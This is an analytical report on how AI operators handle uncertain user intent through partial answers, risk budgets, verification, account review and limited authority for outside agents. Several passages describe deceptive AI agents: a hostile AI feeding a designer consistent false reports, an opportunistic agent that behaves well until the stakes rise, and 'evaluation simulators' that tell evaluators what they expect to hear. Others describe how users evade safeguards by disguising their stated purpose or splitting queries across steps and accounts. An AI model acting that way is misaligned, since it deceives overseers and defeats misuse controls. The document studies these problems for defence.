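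Participants liked full compliance best, whatever their assigned motive. Among the alternatives, they preferred partial compliance, which reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Whether the response matched participants' expectations explained far more of the variation in ratings than motive did. The nine pre-GPT-5 language models that the researchers tested rarely complied partially, perhaps because several reward models that developers use in training ranked partial compliance low.

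In the study, however, partially compliant answers were deliberately vague, with no mention that anything was missing. Participants played a role and judged prewritten answers that they never had to use. Someone who relies on such an answer may feel differently after discovering the omission, as Anthropic's customers did. An operator can keep the useful part of the approach by giving general information and saying plainly what has been left out.

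The ratings also measure satisfaction rather than welfare. A polite answer can please an honest engineer without fixing the server. All the participants were Americans recruited online, and the researchers could not confirm that those given a malicious role stayed in it. The researchers conclude that developers should focus on writing good refusals instead of detecting intent, although they also found that accurate detection would add substantial value by directing refusals at the right people.

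### Choosing among several candidate replies

In *Safety Game*, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026) propose a rule for choosing among several possible replies when the user's intent is unknown. They model the choice as a game in which chance decides whether the reply is tested for helpfulness, as if the user were benign, or for safety, as if the user were malicious. The system must choose a reply, or set the probabilities for picking one at random, without knowing which test it will face.

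The method compares every candidate with a safe fallback such as a refusal. If πᵢ is the probability of giving reply i, Mᵢ its extra helpfulness and Δᵢ its extra risk, the system maximises

Σ πᵢMᵢ

while keeping

Σ πᵢΔᵢ ≤ T,

where T is a risk budget.

In the running example, full help could have M = 1 and Δ = 1, and the intermediate response could have M = 0.6 and Δ = 0.05. A budget of 0.05 selects the intermediate response for everyone. A budget of about 0.12 selects full help for 7.5% of senders and the intermediate response for the rest, which is the same mix as minimax regret. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tune T on a small sample for each task, and their formula doesn't depend on the misuse rate. An operator with bounds on p could derive the budget from minimax regret instead of tuning it.

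Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tested their rule, Safety Game, on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe instructions with 16 prewritten replies to each. They compared it with a filter that discards replies above a risk threshold and gives the most helpful of the rest. Both methods used the same risk scores from the safety classifier Llama Guard. With its best threshold, the filter chose a reply that humans had labelled safe for 338 instructions, while Safety Game did so for 419. They attribute the gain to budgeting risk across the whole mix of replies, which allows borderline replies that a strict cut-off would exclude.

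The result is less informative about honest senders. Every instruction in the test was unsafe, and a reply counted as "safe" if it did not carry out the instruction, so a system that always refused would have scored 440. In a separate test on ordinary requests, where all the candidates were low-risk, the method performed about as well as a simple threshold.

Safety Game also depends on accurate risk scores. If no score is off by more than ε, the operator can guarantee that the true budget is met by lowering T by 2ε, since the candidate's and the fallback's scores may both be wrong. But when a model scores its own replies, the method uses the logarithm of a probability, and averaging logarithms understates the risk of a mix. An even mix of a reply with a 1% risk and one with an 81% risk counts as 9%, although its average risk is 41%. With the smallest model tested, which scored its own replies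 poorly, Safety Game chose unsafe replies more often than any competing method.

### Asking a question first

The system can also ask what the sender is trying to do before it decides. Suppose a clarifying question costs each honest sender 0.05 in lost time, and half of the malicious senders give themselves away in their answers. The system refuses those and fully helps everyone else, for a gain of

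0.95(1 − p) − 49.5p = 0.95 − 50.45p.

Asking the user a question first is better than the intermediate response up to a misuse rate of 0.78%, whereas full help without a question is better only up to 0.42%.

The advantage of asking a question depends on malicious senders answering carelessly. Once they learn to say that they maintain the server, the engineer and the attacker are back in the same request class, and the question only wastes honest people's time. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh study only single replies, as does *Let Them Down Easy!*, so neither provides evidence of how quickly malicious senders would learn this.

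Questions about the task may work better than questions about motive. The system could ask which version of the software the sender runs and what the error log contains, then give instructions for repairing that installation. An attacker can invent the details but still gets a repair guide. Such questions reduce h rather than reveal p, and the honest engineer would probably have had to supply this information anyway.

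### Tasks with no useful partial answer

Some requests have few useful responses between full help and refusal. A description of how exploits work is of little use to a tester who needs a working exploit to check whether a company's defences will stop it. When the fireworks technician asked GPT-5 for numbers, it gave a template without them. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, even though Opus 5 answers the blocked requests. Anthropic offers no fallback for attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

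If the intermediate response in the running example kept only 10% of the benefit but still 5% of the harm, its maximum regret would be 0.71, slightly better than refusing everyone (0.8) but worse than randomising between full help and refusal (0.587). Mixing 23% full help with 77% intermediate response would lower the maximum regret to 0.55, but the operator would again be giving identical senders very different answers. To do much better on such tasks, the operator has to learn something about the sender that the request does not contain.

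## Using verification and account history when users adapt

An operator can learn more about senders by investigating past cases more thoroughly, or by gathering evidence from outside the request, such as proof of identity or account history. Either can settle a decision that the first audit left open. But checking new senders, unlike auditing past cases, gives people a reason to change their behaviour, especially if they mean harm.

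### What a second audit is worth

Suppose investigators resolve half of the 3,000 unresolved cases in the running example. The interval for the misuse rate narrows from 3 percentage points to 1.5, and its position depends on what they find. If they clear all 1,500 senders, it runs from 0.2% to 1.7%. If they confirm misuse in 50 cases, it runs from 0.25% to 1.75%.

Confirming 50 cases is the worst outcome for the operator, because the break-even rate of 1% is then exactly in the middle of the interval. The gain from helping lies between −0.75 and 0.75 per request, and the fractional rule has a maximum regret of 0.375. Any other finding would leave less regret, so the second audit is certain to cut the maximum from 0.587 to 0.375 or lower. For an interval of width w, the ceiling is

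w(b + h)/4.

The guaranteed reduction is 0.212 per request. If b is $50, as in the earlier dollar example, that is about $10.60 per request, or $1.06 million for 100,000 requests. The second audit is therefore worth up to about $700 for each of the 1,500 cases. Resolving the other 1,500 would be worth even more because it would remove the last 0.375, but investigators will probably have left the hardest cases until last.

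An operator that gives every sender the same response benefits much less from the second audit. Its maximum regret is 0.8 before the audit and could still be 0.75 afterwards. The audit also adds little if the operator can mix full help with the earlier intermediate response, because maximum regret then falls only from 0.195 to at most 0.18. Further investigation is most valuable for tasks where the system has no useful response between full help and refusal.

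### Splitting the class by verification

The operator can also ask new senders to prove who they are and what they do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of honest senders and 20% of malicious ones pass the check. Anyone who never applies counts as not passing. If a is the share of honest senders who pass and q is the share of malicious ones, the misuse rate among verified senders is

qp/(qp + a(1 − p)).

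The next table applies this to 100,000 senders at both ends of the original interval.

| Group | If 200 senders are malicious | If 3,200 senders are malicious | Misuse rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 89,820 honest, 40 malicious | 87,120 honest, 640 malicious | 0.04% to 0.73% | Help |
| Everyone else | 9,980 honest, 160 malicious | 9,680 honest, 2,560 malicious | 1.6% to 20.9% | Refuse |

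Each group's interval now lies entirely above or below 1%, so the operator knows whether to help or refuse that group. The operator knows no more than before about the misuse rate of the whole class. It also refuses nearly 10,000 honest people, who could make up more than 98% of the unverified group.

The odds that a verified sender is malicious equal the odds for the whole class multiplied by q/a, where q is the share of malicious senders who pass the check and a is the share of honest senders who pass. At the upper bound, the odds for the class are 1 to 30.25. Helping breaks even at odds of 1 to 99, so q/a can be at most 30.25/99, or about 30.6%. If 90% of honest senders pass, helping verified senders is the right choice as long as no more than 27.5% of malicious senders pass.

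The case for refusing everyone else is weaker because, with q at 20%, it holds only if at least 84% of honest senders verify, and few people will show a passport to ask a single question. If half the honest senders verified, the misuse rate would be between 0.08% and 1.3% among verified senders and between 0.3% and 5% among the rest, so neither decision would be settled.

The operator can estimate *a* from the overall pass rate, since nearly all senders are honest. It cannot observe *q*, because a malicious sender who passes looks like an honest one who passes. It could pay testers to apply under false pretences, but the result would show only how often those testers succeed. The problem is easier because the operator only has to argue that *q* is below the 27.5% limit.

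Helping verified senders and refusing everyone else gains 0.859 per request if the misuse rate p is 0.2%, and 0.238 if it is 3.2%. Giving everyone the intermediate response gains 0.589 and 0.422 at those rates. Verification gains more only if the misuse rate is below about 2%. This comparison doesn't count the trouble verification causes honest people.

### Why an unchecked claim stops working

Asking senders to state their purpose takes much less work than checking their documents. Suppose that when the claim doesn't affect the system's response, 60% of honest senders and 10% of malicious ones mention that they maintain the affected server. The ratio of q to a is then about 17%, better than the 22% for the identity check. The misuse rate among people who make the claim is at most about 0.55%, so the system should help them.

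Once the system does so, malicious senders have a reason to make the claim too, which takes only one sentence. If all of them make it and honest senders don't change their behavior, the upper bound for people who make the claim rises from 0.55% to 5.2%. The claim is then slight evidence of malice, because some honest people don't know to make it. If everyone learns to make it, it carries no information. Economists call free, uncheckable messages *cheap talk*. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 article on refusal policies, lists changing the stated purpose among the easy ways to disguise a harmful query.

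*Strategic classification*, a field of machine learning, studies this problem. It drops the standard assumption that the people being classified will behave like those in the training data, and instead allows them to change their recorded features, by spending effort or money, to get the result they want. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024) studies applicants who must pass a screening classifier and then take a costly test. They apply only if it is worth their while, which depends partly on how the classifier treats people like them. Changing the classifier therefore changes who applies, so the pass rates of past applicants are a poor guide to those of future applicants. An operator would have the same problem if it measured q before verification unlocked anything.

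### Costs that differ between honest and malicious senders

A claim can remain useful as evidence if a user would lose more than they gain by making it falsely. Charging everyone the same fee rarely achieves this. In the earlier dollar example, the help is worth $50 to an honest engineer and causes $4,950 of expected damage if given to an attacker. If the attacker gains what the victim loses, a fee of $60 per question would drive away the engineer but barely deter the attacker.

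A signal has to be harder or riskier for malicious users to send than for honest ones. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, a degree can reveal ability even if it teaches nothing, because studying is harder for less able people. Similarly, a security firm that already has an accreditation can send it to the operator in minutes, while an impostor has to earn, forge or steal one. Showing a passport takes an honest person little effort, but it makes a criminal easier to trace.

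A one-off cost can also separate the two groups if the operator bans people it catches. Suppose verification takes time and trouble worth $60. For an engineer who asks 100 questions a year, that comes to 60 cents a question. An attacker who loses the account after every misuse bears the full $60 each time and also needs a new identity. Because $60 is trivial beside a gain of $4,950, the deterrent has to come mainly from the difficulty of finding another identity.

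Several checks in a row can help. If 95% of honest senders and 45% of malicious ones pass each of two checks, and the results are independent, about 90% of honest senders and 20% of malicious ones pass both. But the same forged papers may get someone through both checks, and then the second adds almost nothing. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (2023) studies how people manipulate their features to get through several classifiers in turn, and how a firm should design the sequence to account for this.

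Letting people try again weakens the check. If each attempt gave a malicious sender an independent 20% chance of passing, 36% would pass within two attempts. Nearly all honest senders would pass too, but the misuse rate among verified senders could be as high as 1.2%, which is above the break-even rate. In practice the attempts are not independent, because a reviewer can compare the new application with the old one.

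### Who gets access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies already use verification to decide who can use their models' more dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes access controls as widely used for both language models and specialised biological tools, with precedents in fields such as human genomics.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic and OpenAI both run schemes with several levels; OpenAI's is called Daybreak. Some of the levels cover *penetration testing*, in which the owner of a system authorises someone to attack it to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (6 October 2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work because it is dual-use, but that defenders need powerful tools too. The current requirements are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification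 Program*.

| Level | Who can apply | What the company checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration, the security work, and account security | Incident response, malware analysis and confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | The same, plus evidence such as accreditation or certified testers, and stricter security | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
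| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | An in-depth review with the US government, including authority to test the systems | Testing of critical systems such as power grids, and research on the most severe techniques |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | Identity, intended use and risk | Fewer refusals on some models for defensive work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | The organisation's capabilities, intended use and risk | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to specialised ones |

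The checks become stricter as the possible harm grows, which fits the payoff model. In the earlier class, h = 1,000,000 and up to one in 1,000 senders is malicious. If 90% of honest senders pass the check, it must let through no more than about one in 1,100 malicious senders. Checking a passport and a selfie is unlikely to stop that many. Anthropic allows at most 25 users per organisation at its highest level and 75 at the one below, and reviews every Specialized Access application in depth.

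Its rules for small testing firms, for example, require evidence that can be checked and is hard for an impostor to produce. A firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent report, work order or client reference. A real firm probably has all of this already. A criminal would have to plan a year ahead or take over a firm that qualifies.

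Approval covers only certain uses. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose at every level. Both companies also restrict approved customers from passing on their access. This makes sense because a verified firm's own customers are unverified, and letting them prompt the model would group them with verified users. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose staff operate the model and give clients only finished, reviewed work.

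Approval for cybersecurity work does not lift Anthropic's biology safeguards, so biologists have a separate route. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government, and at launch Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

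These checks show that a person exists, has certain skills and works for a certain employer, but they don't reveal intent. They should stop many opportunists, who have no credentials and do not want to give their names. They will do less against a state weapons programme that, like Biopreparat, employs qualified scientists who believe their work is harmless.

### How much to reveal about the checks

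Publishing the criteria helps honest applicants prepare, but it also shows impostors what to fake. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) finds that revealing some truthful information about a classifier can make it more accurate, even though people can use the information to manipulate it. This happens when the information helps qualified people pass but isn't enough for unqualified people to do the same.

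Anthropic publishes a long list of acceptable evidence and recommends links it can check independently, such as a public registry, because a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. OpenAI does not tell rejected applicants the details of the checks behind the result. Both policies are defensible because they concern different information. Telling applicants that an accreditation counts helps those who have one. Explaining why an identity check failed could help an honest person with a blurred photograph, but it could also help a forger improve the next attempt.

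### Using account history

An operator can look at how an account has behaved without asking its owner for anything. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5 or Opus 5.5* says the company is refining its safeguards by "factoring in a range of account trust signals", but does not list them. Irregular suggests considering the length of a user's history, the pattern of their requests and how those requests develop. A new user who immediately asks for advanced exploitation techniques is more worrying than one who has done defensive research for years.

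Suppose 80% of honest senders and 20% of malicious ones have accounts that are at least a year old with no known violations. Malicious senders are then a quarter as likely as honest ones to have such an account, so the system should help senders who do. But if a clean year is enough to get help, a patient attacker can open an account and wait. At $20 a month, that costs $240, far less than the possible gain of $4,950. Buying an old account may be quicker. A clean history is therefore better evidence against impulsive misuse than against planned crime.

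People can also hide a bad history by opening a new account. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) studies users who leave out whatever counts against them, and defines a classifier as *truthful* if nobody can do better by withholding information. To be truthful, a system that refuses someone with a suspicious record must also refuse someone with no record, because the suspicious user could otherwise start again with a new account.

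The same condition applies to stated purposes. In the password test by Linder and colleagues, models helped once the openly malicious preamble was removed. To remove the incentive to hide a bad purpose, the system would have to refuse the request with or without the preamble. That makes sense for this request, but it would be far too strict for ordinary ones, because the operator would have to treat every new user like its worst customer.

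### Harm spread over many requests

Irregular points out that people can break a harmful query into steps that each appear benign. A filter that judges one message at a time may approve every step, and each approval can be correct by itself.

Suppose two questions each attract 10,000 honest accounts and 50 malicious ones. The misuse rate for each question is about 0.5%, so with a break-even rate of 1%, the system should answer both. But if the same 50 malicious accounts ask both questions and only 500 honest accounts do, the misuse rate among accounts that ask both is 50/550, or 9.1%. The harm may also be much greater if the answers are dangerous only in combination, so h should be the harm from the whole project.

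Reviewing the whole account lets the operator use the combination as evidence. A person can do the review, since the operator doesn't have to decide within seconds about a pattern that takes weeks to form. In this example, 500 of the 550 accounts are honest, so the operator should investigate before banning anyone. Meanwhile, it can limit an account or monitor its further requests.

Anthropic already acts on accounts as well as single messages. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, allows it to warn users it suspects of violations, or to throttle, limit, suspend or end their access. TIME reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (2025) that the company removes users who consistently try to jailbreak the model. Repeated attempts are useful evidence because an honest person might trigger a filter once by accident but is less likely to try 50 ways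 around it.

Users can avoid account-level review by spreading their requests over several accounts. People who distil models often use thousands of fake accounts, according to Anthropic. Identity checks make each extra account harder to get, which makes account-level review more effective. An operator can also look for accounts that share payment details or behave alike, but this will sometimes link colleagues or strangers who have done nothing wrong.

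### Stolen and borrowed access

Verification makes an account more valuable to thieves. At the upper end of the interval in the verification example, the verified group contains 640 malicious senders, and it can contain at most 880 before refusing becomes the better response. Another 240 malicious senders using stolen or bought accounts would be enough to reverse the decision.

Providers have good reason to check account security as well as identity. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key, and gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to comply. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count, because OpenAI wants one that nobody can copy to another device. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December it will ban long-lived keys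 and require login methods that resist phishing.

Security keys are much less useful against an owner who sells access, since the seller can hand over the key or make requests on the buyer's behalf. The operator then has to notice a change in how the account is used. The risk of losing a verified account also helps discourage selling, provided that the owner cannot easily get another.

### Privacy

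In the verification example, nearly 90,000 honest people prove their identity so that the operator can refuse between 160 and 2,560 malicious ones. The process can be intrusive. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals go through a government ID check and a "know your customer" procedure like those used in banking. The operator or a contractor may then hold a record that links a named person to questions about weaknesses in their employer's systems, and that record would be valuable to an attacker.

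Account-level review adds to the problem because somebody has to keep the conversations. Anthropic requires data retention for its cybersecurity programme, though some organisations are exempt. It is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers store the data on cloud systems they control. Anthropic says that, by default, the customer's own staff carry out any human review.

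Having a company review the evidence seems a good way to handle a stolen password or a rogue employee, since the company wants to catch both. It works less well if the company itself is responsible, because the reviewers work for the suspect. An operator that relies on such reviews should allow for this conflict of interest when it decides which cases count as resolved.

### Honest people who cannot pass

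Some honest users are more likely than others to fail a check. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and does not offer Daybreak in every region. Individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red or for Anthropic's two higher levels, however skilled they are. A self-taught researcher may do the same work as a certified tester but have no credentials to show a reviewer.

Mistakes are also hard to correct. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification. After finding a technical fault in its verification process, the company removed access from some individual accounts, apologised, and invited the users to reapply, without guaranteeing that they would regain access. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. Organisations waiting for a decision on a higher level of access can use a lower level in the meantime if they qualify for it. Anthropic aims to review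 Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, which is a long wait for a company under attack. High demand has made those reviews slower.

Whether an unverified person is worse off depends on what the operator did before adding verification. If it refused everyone, verification gives most honest senders access and leaves the others where they were. If it helped everyone, verification takes help away from honest senders who don't pass. The operator can reduce that loss by giving unverified users an intermediate response, such as an answer from a fallback model, and by accepting different kinds of evidence. An open-source maintainer without a certificate could point to years of public work on the software. Accepting such evidence would also improve the check, because each additional honest person who passes raises a and lowers the misuse rate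 among verified senders.

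## Deciding whether to trust a person or another AI agent

An AI agent that pays a company's bills may be able to pass the job to another firm's agent, and it then has to decide how much to trust that agent. Like intent, trustworthiness cannot be observed directly. It is broader than the intent behind a request, which concerns one use of one answer, because it covers what a person or agent would do in many situations, including some that have never come up.

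### What a good record leaves open

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the outside agent has completed 500 jobs. It could spend up to $2,000 on each and sent every payment to the right place. The company is now considering it for a job in which it could take $49,000. A reliable agent, which would pay the bills correctly whatever the amount, would have the same record so far as an opportunistic one, which might pay correctly only while there is less than $20,000 to take.

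The record does rule out some agents. One that misdirected 1% of its payments would have had less than a 1% chance of completing 500 jobs without an error. But the reliable agent and the opportunist were equally likely to produce this record, so it does not change the odds between them. If the company initially put the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of the reliable agent, they are still 9 to 1 after 500 jobs and would be the same after 5,000.

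The $20,000 threshold could come from self-interest alone. If the agent's owner earns $100 a job and expects 200 more jobs, a theft that ends the relationship costs the owner $20,000 in future fees. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled this kind of relationship, in which one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. People can show that they are reliable only through their actions, so they benefit from building a reputation and, in some situations, from later exploiting it.

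Even an agent with no bad motives can be unpredictable in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows that, for its current patients, the first succeeds 40% of the time and the second 60%. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a drug that improves their blood pressure. Two different internal models of the disease fit all the observed data equally well. One implies success rates of 20% and 80% for the new patients, so an AI using it would choose the second treatment. The other implies rates of 80% and 40%, so an AI using it would choose the first.

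Bellot and his co-authors build on work by Manski and others to derive bounds on what such an AI could prefer. In the example, the AI could believe that the second treatment's success rate is anywhere from 40 percentage points below the first's to 80 points above it. Because this range, called an identified set, includes zero, an observer cannot rule out the AI preferring either treatment. Roughly, the bounds are more informative when the conditions of the new setting were already common in the old one. They would probably be less informative for the outside agent, whose 500 jobs included none with $49,000 at stake.

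These bounds assume that the AI pursues a known objective and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the old setting. An observer who doubts either assumption can predict even less.

### How language models judge people

The company could also have a language model read the record and decide how much trust the agent or its owner deserves. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A closer look at how large language models trust humans*, studied how models make such judgements about people. They compared 43,200 simulated decisions by five models in five scenarios with the decisions of about 1,000 human participants. The tasks included deciding how much to lend a small business owner, whether to trust a babysitter and how much to donate to the founder of a charity.

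The paper has since appeared in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A*. Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (2026), a press release about it, reports that both the models and the human participants favoured people who seemed competent, honest and well-intentioned. The humans tended to merge these qualities into one general impression, while the models scored them more or less separately. Separate scores are easier to inspect, but adding them up could be a mistake, because a high score for competence would make up for a low one for integrity, even though a dishonest person can do more damage if they are competent.

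The models also treated people differently because of their age, religion or gender when every other detail was the same. They often treated older people better, but sometimes worse. Religion had a significant effect, especially on decisions about money, and gender affected decisions in some models and scenarios. Dover said that the models' biases were sometimes stronger and more systematic than those of humans. The biases also differed between models, and in some cases one model favoured a trait that another penalised.

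Differences like these show the minimum size of a model's error. Suppose a model would lend $10,000 to one applicant and $9,000 to another who differs only in religion. If religion has no bearing on repayment, the right amount is the same for both, so at least one figure is wrong by $500 or more. Removing the difference would make the model fairer, but both figures could still be far too high. The loans in the study were hypothetical, so its results cannot show whether the people the models trusted would have repaid their loans.

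*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) measures trust by how much a model is willing to risk. It uses the Trust Game, in which one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return. It finds that GPT-4.1's expectations about other players closely match those of humans. Human-like expectations may not suit dealings with AI agents, since a thousand copies of one agent may all fail in the same way. But it is still useful to define trust by the amount risked, because a company can choose that amount even if it cannot find out what the agent is like.

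### Delegating to an AI that may be hostile

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) work out how much influence to give an AI that may be fully aligned with its user or fully opposed. A designer has to decide which patients to treat. The payoff is 1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who does not, and 0 for leaving a patient untreated.

The designer knows from past data what share of patients needs treatment. The designer can also let the AI use an additional attribute, such as diet or recent travel, whose relation to the illness is unknown. The AI reports how the attribute relates to the need for treatment, and the designer then treats every group in which the report says at least half the patients need treatment. The AI can lie, but the designer would notice a report that contradicted the known share.

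This check still allows a lot of deception. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the attribute splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, for a gain of 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI could instead report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two thirds of the larger group do. This report agrees with the past data, because two thirds of 60% is 40%. The designer then treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

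The designer can limit the damage by choosing an attribute that fewer patients have. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and 10% have the attribute. In the best case all of that 10% need treatment, and in the worst case none do, so the result is between −0.1 and 0.1 per patient. The AI cannot get the designer to treat the other 90%, because at least half of them would have to need treatment. That would be 45% of all patients, and the designer knows that only 30% need it.

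More generally, when fewer than a third of patients need treatment, an attribute that singles out a share q of them can gain or lose at most q. If the AI is hostile with probability α, and the designer weighs the best and worst cases accordingly, the expected result is

(1 − α)q − αq = q(1 − 2α).

The designer should therefore give the AI no influence if α is above one half, and as much as it can use (here q = 30%) if α is below one half. A designer who cannot justify a value for α could use minimax regret. The regret is 0.3 − q if the AI is aligned and q if it is hostile, so q = 15% minimizes the maximum regret, which is then 0.15.

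When between a third and two thirds of patients need treatment, a hostile AI has more ways to lie, so Fudenberg and Liang find that partial trust can be the best choice even when α is known. If 40% need treatment, the designer should trust the AI fully when α is below one third. When α is between one third and one half, the attribute should single out just under 20% of patients, which limits the possible loss to 0.2 instead of 0.6. When α is above one half, the designer should again give the AI no influence.

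The designer can do better by limiting how much the attribute could reveal. Suppose again that 30% of patients need treatment, but the designer can find an attribute that might prove a patient needs treatment and can never prove that they don't. Then even the patients a hostile AI picks have some chance of needing treatment. When α is one half, the best such attribute identifies about 16% of patients as needing treatment and leaves everyone with at least a 16% chance of needing it. The result is about 0.16 in the best case and −0.11 in the worst, so using the AI is worthwhile even though it is as likely to be hostile as aligned.

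The model has no partly aligned AIs and only one round of decisions, so it cannot represent an agent that behaves well until the stakes rise. Fudenberg and Liang cite complementary work by Chen and colleagues (2024), who propose testing an AI without revealing which tasks are real. If the AI cannot fully remember earlier tasks and there are enough tests, a misaligned AI either gives itself away or behaves well to avoid detection. For the company, this would mean staging $49,000 jobs that the outside agent could not tell from real ones.

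### Asking the agent

The company could ask the outside agent whether it would take the money, but the answer is useful only if it is honest. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) examine whether developers can train an AI to be honest about facts the developers cannot observe. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives what the AI believes is most likely. They prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable AI with enough information. Rewarding correct answers therefore looks like a promising way to train for honesty.

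Different AIs can earn the same rewards. Suppose an engineer labels 10,000 pieces of code as correct or faulty, without a mistake. One AI learns to predict whether code is correct, and another learns to predict what the engineer would say. Both get every training example right. They give different answers only when the code contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, and then the second AI says the code is fine. Friedl and colleagues call the second AI an *evaluation simulator*.

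The impossibility theorem applies when the reward follows the evaluator's best guess, and the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. It also assumes that the training method does not favor any of the AIs that perform equally well in training. Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an AI can learn to predict, every AI that earns the highest reward is a simulator.

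The theorem shows that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty. It does not show that dishonesty is likely, or rule out methods that favour honest AIs for some other reason, such as feedback based on an AI's internal workings. Developers can also make more facts observable. The company can check the outside agent's answers about past payments against bank statements, but it cannot do this for answers about a job that has not happened yet.

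### What an agent's choices reveal about its user

Even an honest agent can make bad decisions if it doesn't know what its user wants. In Gupta's hotel example, two customers' agents make the same booking for different reasons. If that hotel were full next time, a new agent with only the booking history would not know what to look for instead.

Gupta tested how much such histories reveal by sending 4,800 requests to two models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano. The models chose among products for invented customers, and an audit then used the choices to bound the difference in how much the customers would value two product improvements. Mini picked the best product in 73% of the main tasks and Nano in 56%, but all 36 of the audit's intervals included zero, so it could not tell which improvement the customers would value more. The audit also could not settle any of the comparisons using choices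 from a simulated agent that always picked the best product.

Recording the customers' preferences helped more. When the models reported the most important preference in their instructions, the audit settled three of nine comparisons for each model. A simple program that directly copied the preferences settled seven. The customers were synthetic and their preferences were already written down, so the experiment does not show how well an agent could discover what a real person wants.

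Some of the uncertainty came from limited data. In a separate simulation, Gupta made choices depend only very weakly on preferences. More than 5,000 observed choices did not settle the question, although unlimited data would have.

An agent that hands over a task should pass on the user's stated preferences along with the history. Gupta proposes a "decision receipt" that separates what the user said, what the agent inferred and what the user later confirmed. Without those labels, the next agent could mistake an inference for the user's instruction.

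### Full authority, limited authority or none

The company still has to decide whether to give the $49,000 job to an outside agent. Suppose giving a reliable agent full authority saves $1,000. Under limited authority, the agent can spend at most $2,000 in total, and a person approves any further spending. This saves $700 if the agent is reliable and loses $2,000 if it is not. Keeping the job in-house saves nothing.

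Let v be the share of agents with this record that would take whatever they could. The company can show only that v is between 0% and 10%. The expected gain is 1,000 − 50,000v dollars with full authority and 700 − 2,700v with limited authority.

| Authority | Gain if v is 0% | Gain if v is 10% | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $1,000 | −$4,000 | $4,430 |
| Limited | $700 | $430 | $300 |
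| None | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |

Limited authority has by far the smallest maximum regret. If the company had to choose between full authority and none, it would keep the job in-house, with a maximum regret of $1,000. It would make the same choice if it narrowed the range for v to between 0% and 5%, because full authority could still lose $1,500. To reduce maximum regret to $300 through better information alone, it would have to lower the upper bound on v to 2.6%.

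If the company could test randomly chosen agents with $49,000 at stake, it would need about 114 tests without a theft to be 95% confident that v was below 2.6%. More $2,000 jobs would not count toward that total, because an opportunist also behaves well in those.

If the cap is low enough, limited authority has the smallest maximum regret even when the company knows nothing about v. With a $2,000 cap and v anywhere from 0% to 100%, limited authority has a maximum regret of $2,000, compared with $1,000 for keeping the job, so the company should keep the job. If the company can lower the cap to $800 and still save $700, the maximum regret of limited authority falls to $800, making it the better choice. Limited authority has a smaller maximum regret than either full authority or none whenever the cap is below the full benefit of $1,000 and limited authority still saves something.

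The cap works well here because it keeps 70% of the benefit while leaving only about 4% of the possible loss. In the simplest case of Fudenberg and Liang's model, halving the AI's influence halves both the benefit and the possible loss. A company whose savings came mostly from a few large bills would be closer to that case, so a cap would help it much less.

A cap can also change how the agent behaves. The opportunist stands to lose $20,000 in future fees, so taking $2,000 would not be worth it. Better information about v would help the company choose, but it would not make the agent less likely to steal.

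### Keeping losses within the cap

The cap has to cover everything the agent could take before anyone checks. If the company hands over 100 jobs with a $2,000 limit on each and reviews the payments once a year, it could lose $200,000. That is more than the opportunist would earn in future fees, so the limit would no longer deter theft. The same problem arises if 50 copies of an agent work for the company at once, or if the agent passes parts of the job to others with spending limits of their own.

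Future fees deter theft only while the agent's owner expects more work. An owner who is about to close the business has little to lose by stealing, and the company hiring the agent may not know about the closure. The company should therefore cap the money it entrusts to the agent at an amount it could afford to lose, even on the last job.

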